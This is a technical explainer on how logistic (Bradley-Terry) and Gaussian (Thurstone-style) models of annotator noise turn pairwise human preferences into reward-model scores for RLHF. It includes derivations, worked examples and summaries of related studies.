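# Logistic and Gaussian models of preference noise in reward modelling

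## How noisy choices become reward scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good people would judge the response to be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model on their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores.

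The choices are noisy. Two annotators often pick different responses from the same pair, and one annotator may choose differently on different days. Any method that recovers scores from such data has to assume something about the noise. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, also called the logistic model, which uses a logistic curve and assumes that every response has the same fixed amount of noise. An older approach, from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, treats the noise as normally distributed and lets some items be noisier than others. The Gaussian reward model builds on this approach by learning a mean and a variance for each response.

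### From comparisons to a likelihood

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari player and asked them to mark the better clip. The contractors could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. The fitting procedure is much the same for a language model, with two responses to one prompt in place of the two clips.

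Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of responses a and b to the same prompt, and call the difference r(a) − r(b) the margin. The logistic model turns the margin into a probability of preference:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A link function converts the margin, which is the first response's reward score minus the second's, into the probability that a rater prefers the first response. The logistic link gives a probability of one half at a margin of zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows.

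The scores come from maximum likelihood: training looks for the network weights under which the observed choices are most probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard implementation. An engineer takes a language model, adds a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into one number, runs the chosen and the rejected response through it, and minimises the average over the dataset of

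−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a's score is higher than b's by a margin of 1. The model then gives a 0.731 probability that the annotator will choose a. If the annotator does choose a, the loss is 0.313 and the next update widens the margin a little. If the annotator chooses b, the loss is 1.313 and the update narrows the margin. The formula uses only the margin, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

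Some datasets have several annotators per pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train on the soft label c, the share of annotators who preferred a, with the loss

−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)],

where p is the model's probability for a. An ordinary binary label is the special case in which c is 1 or 0. For a single pair the loss is smallest when p equals c, so if three annotators out of four prefer a, the logistic model aims for a margin of log 3, about 1.10.

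A soft label records how people's votes split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) distinguishes it for this reason from label smoothing, which only softens hard labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares two other ways to handle multiple votes: aggregating them into one label, or using each vote as a separate training example. Using separate examples amounts to using the soft label, since the losses for m votes on one pair sum to m times the soft-label loss. A majority label discards the split, so three-to-one and four-to-nil votes get the same label.

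These datasets are also very sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with a chatbot arena, where people vote between competing language models. The arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response is compared only once, with one other response. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response, let alone a separate noise level. The network can estimate scores only because responses share features, so evidence about one response carries over to others like it.

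### One rule, two curves

Both the logistic and the Gaussian model follow from one rule. At the moment of choosing, the annotator assigns each response an unobserved value, its latent utility, which consists of a mean and a random error:

U(a) = r(a) + e(a) and U(b) = r(b) + e(b).

The annotator prefers a when U(a) exceeds U(b), which happens exactly when e(b) − e(a) is smaller than the margin. The probability of preferring a is therefore the cumulative distribution of e(b) − e(a) at the margin, so the distribution chosen for the errors determines the link function. Economists call this a random utility model, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents the logistic and Gaussian curves as instances of it.

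Take first the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest value in a big sample. Its cumulative distribution is exp(−e^(−t)) and its density is e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)). Let both errors be independent standard Gumbel variables, and let m be the margin. If e(a) happens to equal t, response a wins when e(b) falls below t + m, which has probability exp(−e^(−t−m)). Averaging over all values of t gives

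P(a over b) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) exp(−e^(−t−m)) dt.

The substitution v = e^(−t) reduces this to the integral of exp(−v(1 + e^(−m))) from zero to infinity, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), the logistic curve σ(m). If both errors have scale q instead of 1, the same steps give σ(m/q).

Now let the errors be independent and normal, with variances s(a)² and s(b)². The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. Hence

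P(a over b) = Φ( (r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. This is the probit link. Fang and colleagues put it into the same loss as before, with this probability as p, and use a network with two outputs, one for the mean and one for the variance. When all the variances are equal the formula reduces to what *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model.

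If response a's mean reward exceeds b's by a margin of 1, the logistic model predicts that a is preferred with probability 0.731. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 on each response, the probability is Φ(1/√2), or 0.760. Raising the variance of b from 1 to 9 while keeping both means fixed lowers it to Φ(1/√10), or 0.624. A logistic model with fixed noise can predict 0.624 only by shrinking the margin to about 0.51.

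The probabilities 0.731 and 0.760 differ partly because the two models use different noise scales. A standard Gumbel error has variance π²/6, or about 1.64, so each response is noisier in the logistic model than in the Gaussian one, where the variance is 1. Gaussian models also vary in their conventions. Sun and colleagues set the variance of the difference between the two errors to 1, rather than the variance of each error, so a margin of 1 gives a probability of 0.841.

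The derivation does not specify where the noise comes from. It could come from annotators who would answer differently if asked again. Sun and colleagues instead assume that each annotator is consistent but has their own bias for or against each response, and that the randomness comes from which annotator the developer draws from the population. If these biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is the same logistic curve. A dataset with one vote per pair is compatible with both explanations.

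### Thurstone's cases and the logistic form

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. He supposed that an observer's inner reaction to a specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and he called the standard deviation of these reactions the specimen's discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous specimen has a large one. His law of comparative judgment, in slightly modernised symbols, is

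S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ s₁ s₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two specimens, s₁ and s₂ are their dispersions, and ρ is the correlation between their fluctuations in a single judgment. The term x₁₂ is the normal deviate for the observed proportion of judgments favouring specimen 1 (a proportion of 0.5 gives zero, and 0.84 gives roughly 1). When ρ is zero, the equation is the probit formula above, solved for the margin.

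Thurstone then simplified his law of comparative judgment in steps. Case I is the full equation for one observer who judges every pair many times. Case II applies it to a group in which each person judges each pair once. Case III sets the correlation to zero. Case IV also assumes that the dispersions differ only slightly, which makes the equation linear. Case V assumes that they are all equal, which gives the equal-variance probit model. For Case I, Thurstone had to assume that the correlation was constant, and he then needed at least five specimens, which supply ten proportions for nine unknowns: four scale values, four dispersions and the correlation.

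Thurstone's Case II, which covers judgments pooled from a group, is the closest to an RLHF dataset. The normal distribution is part of how he defined the scale for a single observer, but for a group it is an assumption, which he thought safe only "if the group is not split in some curious way". *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator their own utility function and averages the resulting win probabilities. Suppose one annotator has a margin of 3 in favour of a and another has a margin of 1 in favour of b. With logistic noise, they choose a with probabilities 0.953 and 0.269, so the pooled probability is 0.611. Their average margin of 1 would predict 0.731, so the disagreement between them appears as extra noise in the pooled data.

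Unequal dispersions also distort distances. In a companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone takes three specimens, A, B and C, each with 1.5 times the dispersion of the one before. B lies one A-dispersion above A, and C lies one B-dispersion above B. Judges should then prefer B to A, and C to B, 71% of the time. Case V would therefore give the two gaps equal widths, although the upper gap is 1.5 times as wide as the lower.

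For that reason Thurstone wanted an experimental test before anyone assumed equal dispersions, and he published one in 1932 in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*. He had 250 pupils at a Chicago high school choose, for each pair from a list of thirteen nationalities and races, the one they would rather associate with. Across the 78 pairs, the proportions predicted by Case V differed from the observed ones by 0.0355 on average. The average error was 0.0249 for Case III, which gave each group its own dispersion. Some improvement was likely because Case III had twelve more free parameters and Thurstone judged the fit on the same data he had used to estimate them. However, the largest errors under Case V involved the group about which the pupils' attitudes seemed to vary most.

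Ernst Zermelo studied the logistic form in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 in a paper on ranking by paired comparisons. In their version, every item has a positive strength, and item i beats item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as e^r makes this probability a logistic function of the difference in r. Christiano and colleagues brought this form into deep reinforcement learning from human feedback and likened their rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

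Their noise model added to the logistic function an assumed 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one option is far better. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, and a margin of 1 gives 0.708. The implementation that Lambert describes as canonical in 2026 has no such term.

### Disagreement noise and model uncertainty

Disagreement noise, one of two things that "uncertainty" about a reward can mean, is the variation in human judgments that would remain with unlimited data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among its causes. It adds that some tasks may have no single correct preference, as when one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. Hidden context is any such factor that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward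 model, such as the annotator's identity.

Model uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that a standard reward model, which returns a single score, does not account for this uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) demonstrates it with ten reward models that were trained independently on the same dataset with the same settings, yet assign different scores to the same response. Because all ten learned from the same votes, the spread in their scores does not measure how much the annotators disagreed.

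The two can come apart completely. If a thousand annotators split evenly over a pair, disagreement is at its maximum, yet anyone with the data knows the probability of preference to within a few percentage points. For an unusual prompt that resembles nothing in the dataset, every annotator might agree and the model would still have no good basis for a score. (The technical literature often says aleatoric for disagreement noise and epistemic for model uncertainty.)

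Model uncertainty and annotator disagreement also need different measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates model uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble (several networks trained for the same task) and disagreement from the spread of several human annotations. Christiano and colleagues had also used an ensemble, sending the contractors the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks. The variance in a Gaussian reward model is meant to capture disagreement noise, so more data should make the estimate of s(a)² more precise but should not drive it towards zero.

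### The curve and the noise level are separate choices

Comparing a Bradley-Terry reward model with a Gaussian one changes both the link function and whether the noise is fixed or learned, but either link can be used with fixed or learned noise. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) keep Gumbel errors and the logistic link but let the noise scale q depend on the prompt, so that the probability is σ(m/q), where m is the margin. At a margin of 1, a prompt with q = 2 gives a probability of 0.622, compared with 0.731 in the ordinary logistic model. They apply this to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and predict q with a small network whose output is limited to between one half and 2. They do not claim that the fitted scale is annotator noise, since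 it may also absorb errors from the auxiliary models they use to fit it.

| | Noise fixed and equal | Noise learned |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | Bradley-Terry reward model | One scale per prompt (Khorasani and colleagues) |
| Probit link | Equal-variance probit model (Case V) | Gaussian reward model, one variance per response |

One reason learned noise is so often modelled as Gaussian is that the difference between two normal errors is normal whatever their variances, so each response can have its own variance. The difference between two Gumbel errors is logistic only if they share a scale; otherwise, its distribution has no formula as simple. Setting the scale per prompt or per annotator avoids this problem, because both responses in a pair then share it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, describes annotator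 scales, or "rationality parameters", as a common way to model differences between people, with the drawback that one number has to describe a person in every context.

If a Gaussian reward model outperforms a Bradley-Terry model in an experiment, the cause could be the shape of the noise or the learned variance. The equal-variance probit model is the natural control because it differs from the Bradley-Terry model only in the shape of the noise and from the Gaussian reward model only in its fixed variance.

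## The case for the logistic model with fixed noise

The Bradley-Terry reward model is simple. Training minimises a convex loss, each response gets one number, and the preference probabilities determine those numbers up to a constant. Its supporters add that this is usually enough, because a reward model is mainly used to rank responses.

### A convex loss and a single score

When an annotator prefers a to b and the margin is m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its second derivative in m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is always positive, so the loss is convex. Since a margin is one score minus another, the loss over a whole dataset is also convex in the scores, and any local minimum is a global one. The same holds for the weights of the final linear layer if the developer freezes the rest of the language model. Training the whole network removes this guarantee, because the scores are no longer linear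 in the weights.

This advantage comes more from the fixed noise than from the logistic curve, since the equal-variance probit loss is also convex. Learning the noise makes the loss non-convex. Suppose a beats b at a margin of 1, and let s be the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. The probit loss is −log Φ(1/s), which rises from 0 towards log 2 as s grows. A convex function cannot rise and then level off.

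However, convexity does not guarantee that finite scores minimize the loss. If a beat b in their only comparison, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so the gap between freely adjustable scores would grow without limit. Reward models avoid this partly because responses share features and partly because developers stop training early. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that developers most commonly train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

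With the noise fixed, each preference probability corresponds to exactly one margin, so anyone who knew the probabilities would know the scores up to a shift. (If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own shift.)

### Convergence with sparse comparisons

Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, far more than the N/2 in a typical reward-modelling dataset. In 1973 Springall instead predicted Bradley-Terry scores as a linear function of features, which reduces fitting to ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Sun, Shen and Ton prove a convergence result for the version that predicts scores with a neural network in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the conference version of their 2024 paper.

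The proof assumes that the true reward is an unknown smooth function of an embedding, a list of d numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response. A feed-forward network scores each embedding, and training is assumed to get close to the best fit that the network allows. The proof also assumes that annotators choose according to the logistic model and that near-certain outcomes are rare. Under these conditions, the predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows, and the predicted margins converge to the true margins over most of the embedding space.

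Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks as n^(−(1+α)k / ((1+α)k + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the dimension of the embedding, k measures the smoothness of the reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare near-certain outcomes are. With k = 2 and α = 1, this gives n^(−1/2) for an embedding of four numbers, but about n^(−0.004) for an embedding of a thousand. With the larger embedding, going from 40,000 to 80,000 comparisons shrinks this term by 0.3%, while the squared logarithm that multiplies it grows by more than 13%, so the bound gets looser. The theorem shows that the error approaches zero as n grows without limit, but it does not explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons.

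The proof also shows which comparisons are informative about distances. The error in a margin is roughly the error in the probability p divided by p(1 − p). This multiplies the error by 4 when p is 0.5 and by about 101 when p is 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

### Getting the order right

Sun and colleagues then argue that the Bradley-Terry model, though sound, is not necessary. Suppose a developer samples many responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the choice unchanged, even if it makes the predicted probabilities wrong.

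Their argument rests on the weak assumption that an annotator's probability of picking the truly better response is at least one half and rises with the gap in true reward. The logistic model and the equal-variance probit model both satisfy this assumption. Since annotators are then right more often than wrong on every pair, the ranking that best matches their labels is the true ranking. The assumption excludes cases where some responses are noisier than others, because it makes the error rate depend only on the gap.

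The formal guarantee is much weaker than the intuition. If a model agrees with the labels with probability at least 1 − δε, and annotators are accurate enough on all but a fraction κ of pairs, the model orders pairs correctly with probability at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model must match 99.5% of the labels and annotators must be right about 97% of the time on nearly every pair, but the guaranteed probability is only 0.7 − κ. In the experiments that accompany the proof, at least 5% of the labels were wrong, so no model could be expected to match 99.5% of new labels.

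Some kinds of training also depend on the differences between scores, not just their order. In RLHF, developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the original language model. The ideal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two responses were equally likely at first and have scores of 0 and 1, with λ = 1, the better response ends up with probability 0.731. Doubling both scores keeps the order but raises that probability to 0.881. The argument from order therefore applies better to best-of-N sampling than to reinforcement learning with a penalty.

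### The classifier alternative

If only the order of the scores matters, a developer can train on individual responses instead of pairs. Sun and colleagues label each response as a winner or a loser, train a classifier to predict the label from the response's embedding, and use the predicted log-odds of winning as the score. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees, whereas their Bradley-Terry model needs a network that scores both responses and subtracts one score from the other.

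The classifier estimates how often a response beats a random opponent, known in voting theory as a Borda score. Suppose the noise is logistic, and half of the opponents have a true score of 0 and half have a true score of 2. A response with a true score of 1 wins half the time, so its log-odds are 0. A response with a true score of 3 wins 84.2% of the time, so its log-odds are 1.67. The classifier ranks the two correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 2 to 1.67.

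### More than 12,000 simulated runs

To compare the two approaches, Sun and colleagues took three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and a fine-tuned version of each. Every model generated ten responses to each of roughly 42,000 prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset and a similar number from its Helpful dataset. An existing open-source reward model supplied the "true" reward, and a simulated annotator picked the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in true reward and β is the annotator's reliability. Six values of β, from 0.5 to 10, gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. The researchers also varied the number of labels, from 5,000 to 40,000, and how they chose pairs. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

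The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier network and a classifier made of boosted decision trees. To test these, they had each language model generate 500 responses per prompt, kept the response that the trained reward model scored highest, and measured the gain in true reward.

The classifiers generally gained more than the Bradley-Terry network. With 40,000 labels, the network did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell faster as errors increased. With β held at 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size.

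These results support the argument from order more than they support the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated annotators followed the logistic model exactly (changing β only rescales the scores), so the Bradley-Terry network had the correct likelihood and still usually performed worse. However, Sun and colleagues used a single default configuration for each type of model and expected tuning to improve the results. The simulation also gave every response the same noise, so the runs cannot show how either method handles responses that divide people.

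A further set of runs compared responses to different prompts. Such pairs tend to differ more in true reward, so the simulated annotator made fewer mistakes and the resulting reward models improved more. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. The advice to compare close responses applies to measuring the size of a gap, whereas best-of-N sampling depends only on its sign. It is uncertain whether the benefit would carry over to human annotators, who may find it harder to compare a poem with a tax answer than to compare two poems, a difficulty the simulation did not include.

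### What equal noise assumes of annotators

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model, with logistic noise whose scale is fixed at 1. The choice of 1 doesn't matter, because setting the scale to 2 and doubling every score would give the same probabilities. The substantial assumption is that the scale is the same for every comparison.

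The model assumes the same noise level for every response, prompt and annotator. This means that judgments of a plain factual answer vary as much as judgments of a sarcastic joke, and that people are as consistent about political questions as about arithmetic. It also means that, for a given difference in reward, a careful expert is as likely as a hurried contractor to choose the worse of two responses. Few people would defend this as a description of annotators, but the model can be defended on practical grounds because most datasets are too sparse to support a more detailed one.

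### Disagreement as a small margin

Because the noise is fixed, the logistic model can represent disagreement only through the margin. If annotators split 60 to 40, the best-fitting margin is log(60/40), or 0.405. If they split 90 to 10, it is log 9, or 2.197.

Suppose two pancake recipes are almost identical and 60% of annotators slightly prefer the first. On a prompt about abortion, 60% strongly prefer a direct answer and 40% strongly prefer a refusal. Both pairs get a margin of 0.405, so the scores don't distinguish the contested pair from the pair of near-equals. A margin can also be small because the network has learned little about responses of that kind.

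A defender can reply that 0.405 is the right value for the model's purpose, which is to predict how a randomly drawn annotator will vote. It predicts that the annotator will choose the first response 60% of the time, which is correct for both pairs. The model also gives a measure of disagreement, the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the 60–40 split and 0.09 for the 90–10 split.

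Fixing the noise becomes a limitation when a response appears in several comparisons. If a beats b by 60 to 40, and b beats c by 60 to 40, the margins add up to 0.811, and the model has to predict that a beats c 69% of the time. If people actually prefer a to c by 90 to 10, no set of three scores can fit all the votes. A model with separate noise levels has more flexibility to fit them, for instance by treating b as a divisive response. Datasets that compare each response only once contain no such triples, which makes it hard to refute the assumption of equal noise or to replace it.

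### Adding uncertainty under the logistic link

Developers can add uncertainty to the Bradley-Terry model without changing the link, which answers the common objection that the model carries none. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to do so. Each gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, which together define an interval around r. If response a has the interval 0.5 to 1.5 and response b has the interval −0.5 to 0.5, the margin could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the probability that a wins could be from 0.5 to 0.881.

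Three of the methods use the spread of several predictions to estimate uncertainty. One trains 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, a second trains eight sets of low-rank adjustments to the language model's weights, and the third makes 20 predictions with a single network, switching off random parts of it each time. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so two networks could produce the same margins but scores that all differ by 5, which would look like uncertainty. To prevent this, the ensembles are trained with an added penalty that keeps scores centred on zero.

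The remaining method is Bayesian and uses the convexity of the loss. It trains only a final linear layer and approximates the range of plausible weights with a normal distribution, whose width depends on the curvature of the loss. The uncertainty is small for responses whose features resemble differences that the training data covered well. To save computation, the method uses a simplified curvature that depends only on the features of the compared responses, not on which one won. It therefore measures model uncertainty but ignores disagreement between voters. Ten votes that split 6 to 4 reduce the uncertainty exactly as much as ten votes on the same pair that split 9 to 1.

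Ensembles also measure model uncertainty through their spread, but they estimate disagreement too. *RewardUQ* uses a standard formula to split the variance of a vote into model uncertainty, which is the variance of the predicted probability p across models, and disagreement noise, which is the average of p(1 − p). Suppose two networks both predict 0.6. The total variance is 0.24, and all of it is disagreement noise. If one network predicts 0.9 and the other 0.3, the average prediction is still 0.6 and the total variance is still 0.24, but now 0.09 is model uncertainty and 0.15 is disagreement noise. The disagreement estimate still depends only on the margins, so it cannot distinguish a contested pair from a pair of nearly equal responses.

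The researchers trained these models on three preference datasets, using language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on a benchmark called RewardBench. Their scoring rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident mistakes. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings but trailed the 20 small networks on one dataset. The size of the language model, and whether developers had already tuned it for reward modelling, mattered more than the choice of method. The study did not test the reward models in reinforcement learning. Each test pair had one preferred response, so the results provide little evidence of how well the methods predict divided votes.

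Giving each annotator a separate scale addresses disagreement more directly. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version in which annotator k prefers a to b with probability σ(α_k m), where m is the margin and α_k is that annotator's reliability. At a margin of 1, an annotator with α = 2 chooses a 88% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 chooses a only 27% of the time. An annotator might have a negative α because they misread the instructions or wanted to sabotage the data. Reversing the sign of every score and every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to choose the signs some other way, such as by assuming that most annotators are honest.

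In an older method, Crowd-BT, each annotator instead has a fixed probability q of reporting the choice that the logistic model generates, and otherwise reports the opposite. With q = 0.9, an annotator picks the higher-scoring response at most 90% of the time, however large the margin, whereas an annotator with a low positive α becomes reliable once the margin is wide enough. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who sometimes click the wrong button, and the α scale suits those who have trouble with close calls. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) treats such models as a critical extension for crowdsourced evaluations, where participants' quality can vary widely.

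Both methods measure disagreement noise and assign it to people. The developer needs to know who cast each vote and to have many votes from each person. Even then, the scale treats a difference in values as a difference in reliability. An annotator who holds a minority view on politics but agrees with everyone about arithmetic gets an intermediate α, so the fitted model gives too little weight to their arithmetic judgments.

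## The case for learning a mean and a variance

The Gaussian reward model models noise as a property of the response instead of the annotator, so it can learn from anonymous votes. Its proponents argue that some responses divide people more than others, and that a reward model needs a variance as well as a mean for each response to record this.

### Preferences that depend on hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly improves the answers for most users and badly hurts the few who need the money. Income is the hidden context, since the reward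 model never receives it.

Response a has value u(a, h) in hidden context h. The context could be the annotator's income, the day of the week, or which of two labelling instructions the annotator followed. An annotator in context h prefers a to b when u(a, h) exceeds u(b, h), so the probability of preferring a is the share of contexts in which that happens. The context can also represent random mistakes. If h consists of independent normal errors with the same variance for every response, the result is the equal-variance probit model.

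The Gaussian reward model learns a normal distribution for each response, meant to describe how u(a, h) varies with h. Suppose 80% of students value the information about the grant at −1 and 20% value it at 9. The values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. A developer could read the responses with the highest variances, or penalise divisive answers by giving each response a risk-averse score, equal to a low quantile of its distribution.

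Siththaranjan and colleagues also define a measure for a whole dataset. They divide the variance of the means across responses by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. If the variance of the means is 3 and the average variance within a response is 1, the ratio is 0.75, and under the model, the remaining quarter of the variation comes from hidden context.

The argument matters more because most of the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* came from differences in what people wanted rather than from careless annotation, so more care would not remove them. The paper examined two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found disagreements that went beyond slight preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs respectively. When the researchers classified a sample of these by hand, differing tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of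 cases, and errors in the responses, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% and 24%.

### What the second number can express

The probit formula can be shortened to Φ(m/S), where m is the margin and S is the combined standard deviation, √(s(a)² + s(b)²). A 60–40 split requires an m/S of about 0.25. The logistic model gave the pancake recipes and the abortion answers the same margin, but with the probit formula the recipes could have a margin of 0.25 and an S of 1, and the abortion answers a margin of 2.5 and an S of 10.

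The Gaussian model can also fit the three results that the logistic model could not, where a beat b and b beat c by 60 to 40 but a beat c by 90 to 10. It does so if a, b and c have means of 0.91, 0 and −0.91, and standard deviations of 1, 3.43 and 1. Then a and c differ by 1.81 with an S of 1.41, which gives 90%. Each of them differs from b by only 0.91 with an S of 3.58, which gives 60%. In this fit, b is a divisive response that does moderately well against anything. The fit alone is weak evidence that b really is divisive, since the model used six numbers to match three proportions.

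### Two outputs and one loss

When the annotator chooses a, the loss is −log Φ(z), where z = m/S. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the final layer of Llama 2 7B, an open language model, with a linear layer that has two outputs. One output is the mean. The other, f, can be any real number, so they convert it into a standard deviation with the softplus function, log(1 + e^f), which is always positive. Both outputs share all the earlier layers, so the second one adds only a few thousand weights.

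Researchers also keep the noise positive in other ways. Fang and colleagues apply softplus to get the variance instead of the standard deviation. A third option is to treat f as the logarithm of the standard deviation and exponentiate it. *Diverging Preferences* takes the absolute value of f and adds 0.1. When f is 0, these four methods give standard deviations of 0.69, 0.83, 1 and 0.1, so a new network may start with different noise levels depending on the method.

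The added 0.1 keeps the loss from becoming very large. If a pair has an S of 0.05 and the annotator picks the response whose mean score is 0.5 lower, z is −10 and the loss is about 53. With a floor of 0.1 on each standard deviation, S is at least 0.14, and the same mistake gives a loss of at most 8.5.

### How a vote changes the variance

Let φ be the standard normal density and let g = φ(z)/Φ(z), which is always positive. When the annotator chooses a, the gradients of the loss are

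∂L/∂r(a) = −g/S and ∂L/∂r(b) = g/S,

∂L/∂s(a) = g z s(a)/S² and ∂L/∂s(b) = g z s(b)/S².

Gradient descent always raises the mean of the chosen response and lowers the mean of the rejected one. Both standard deviations shrink if the model already ranked the chosen response higher (z is positive) and grow if it ranked the pair the other way (z is negative).

Suppose a has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while b has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Then S is 2.24, z is 0.447 for a vote for a, and a has a 67.3% chance of winning under the model. The table shows one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5, treating both means and both standard deviations as freely adjustable.

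| | Before the vote | After a vote for a | After a vote for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a | 1 | 1.120 | 0.753 |
| Mean of b | 0 | −0.120 | 0.247 |
| Standard deviation of a | 1 | 0.976 | 1.049 |
| Standard deviation of b | 2 | 1.952 | 2.099 |
| Predicted chance that a wins | 0.673 | 0.715 | 0.586 |

A vote for b, the less expected choice, has about twice the effect of a vote for a. If annotators choose a 67.3% of the time, the two effects cancel on average. If they choose a only 60% of the time, the votes for b have the larger total effect, so the standard deviations grow and the margin narrows. In general, the variance rises when the votes are closer than the model predicted and falls when they are more lopsided.

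Most of the adjustment still comes from the means. After the vote for a, z rises from 0.447 to 0.568, and the change in the means alone would have raised it to 0.555. The variances' share of the adjustment shrinks as the margin narrows. When the two means are equal, z is zero and the variances get no gradient, so the model can't learn from an even split between the two responses how divisive they are. It has to learn that from pairs with a clear margin, where the votes are closer than the margin would suggest.

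A single vote also can't show which response is the noisy one. The standard deviation of b moved twice as far as that of a only because it started twice as large. The gradient with respect to the variance is g z/(2S²) for both responses. Estimating the two variances separately requires votes that compare each response, or responses like it, with others.

### What the model assumes about annotators

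The model gives a response the same variance whatever it is compared with. This works for a sarcastic joke, which some people will enjoy and others won't, but less well for disagreements about length. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Annotators who disagree about this pair might agree completely about two short answers, so the noise comes more from the contrast between the responses than from either one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead learns a scale function separate from the reward, so the noise level is not a property of each response.

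The Gaussian model also assumes that opinions of a response follow a bell curve. In the earlier example, students value the grant information at −1 or 9. If they all value an answer without it at 0, a normal distribution with the correct mean of 1 and standard deviation of 4 predicts that 60% of students will prefer the answer with the grant, but only 20% do. The mean of a normal distribution is also its median, so the model always predicts that a majority will prefer the response with the higher mean. To match the votes, it has to give the grant answer a mean below zero, whatever the variance. The model can still flag that answer as divisive, but it cannot both predict this vote correctly and give the answer the higher mean that the minority's strong need would justify.

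The model also assumes that the noise in the two responses is independent. This assumption is a poor fit when the noise comes from hidden context, because the same annotator, with the same income and tastes, judges both responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues define preferences with one context h for both responses, but their loss treats the two values as independent.

Their own synthetic test shows the difference. Each response is a number between 0 and 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number, but for responses from 0.8 up, one coin flip determines whether the annotator values them all at double their number or at zero. An annotator comparing 0.9 and 0.85 either values them at 1.8 and 1.7 and picks 0.9, or values both at zero and picks at random, so 0.9 wins 75% of the time. If each response had a separate coin, as the loss assumes, 0.9 would win only 62.5% of the time.

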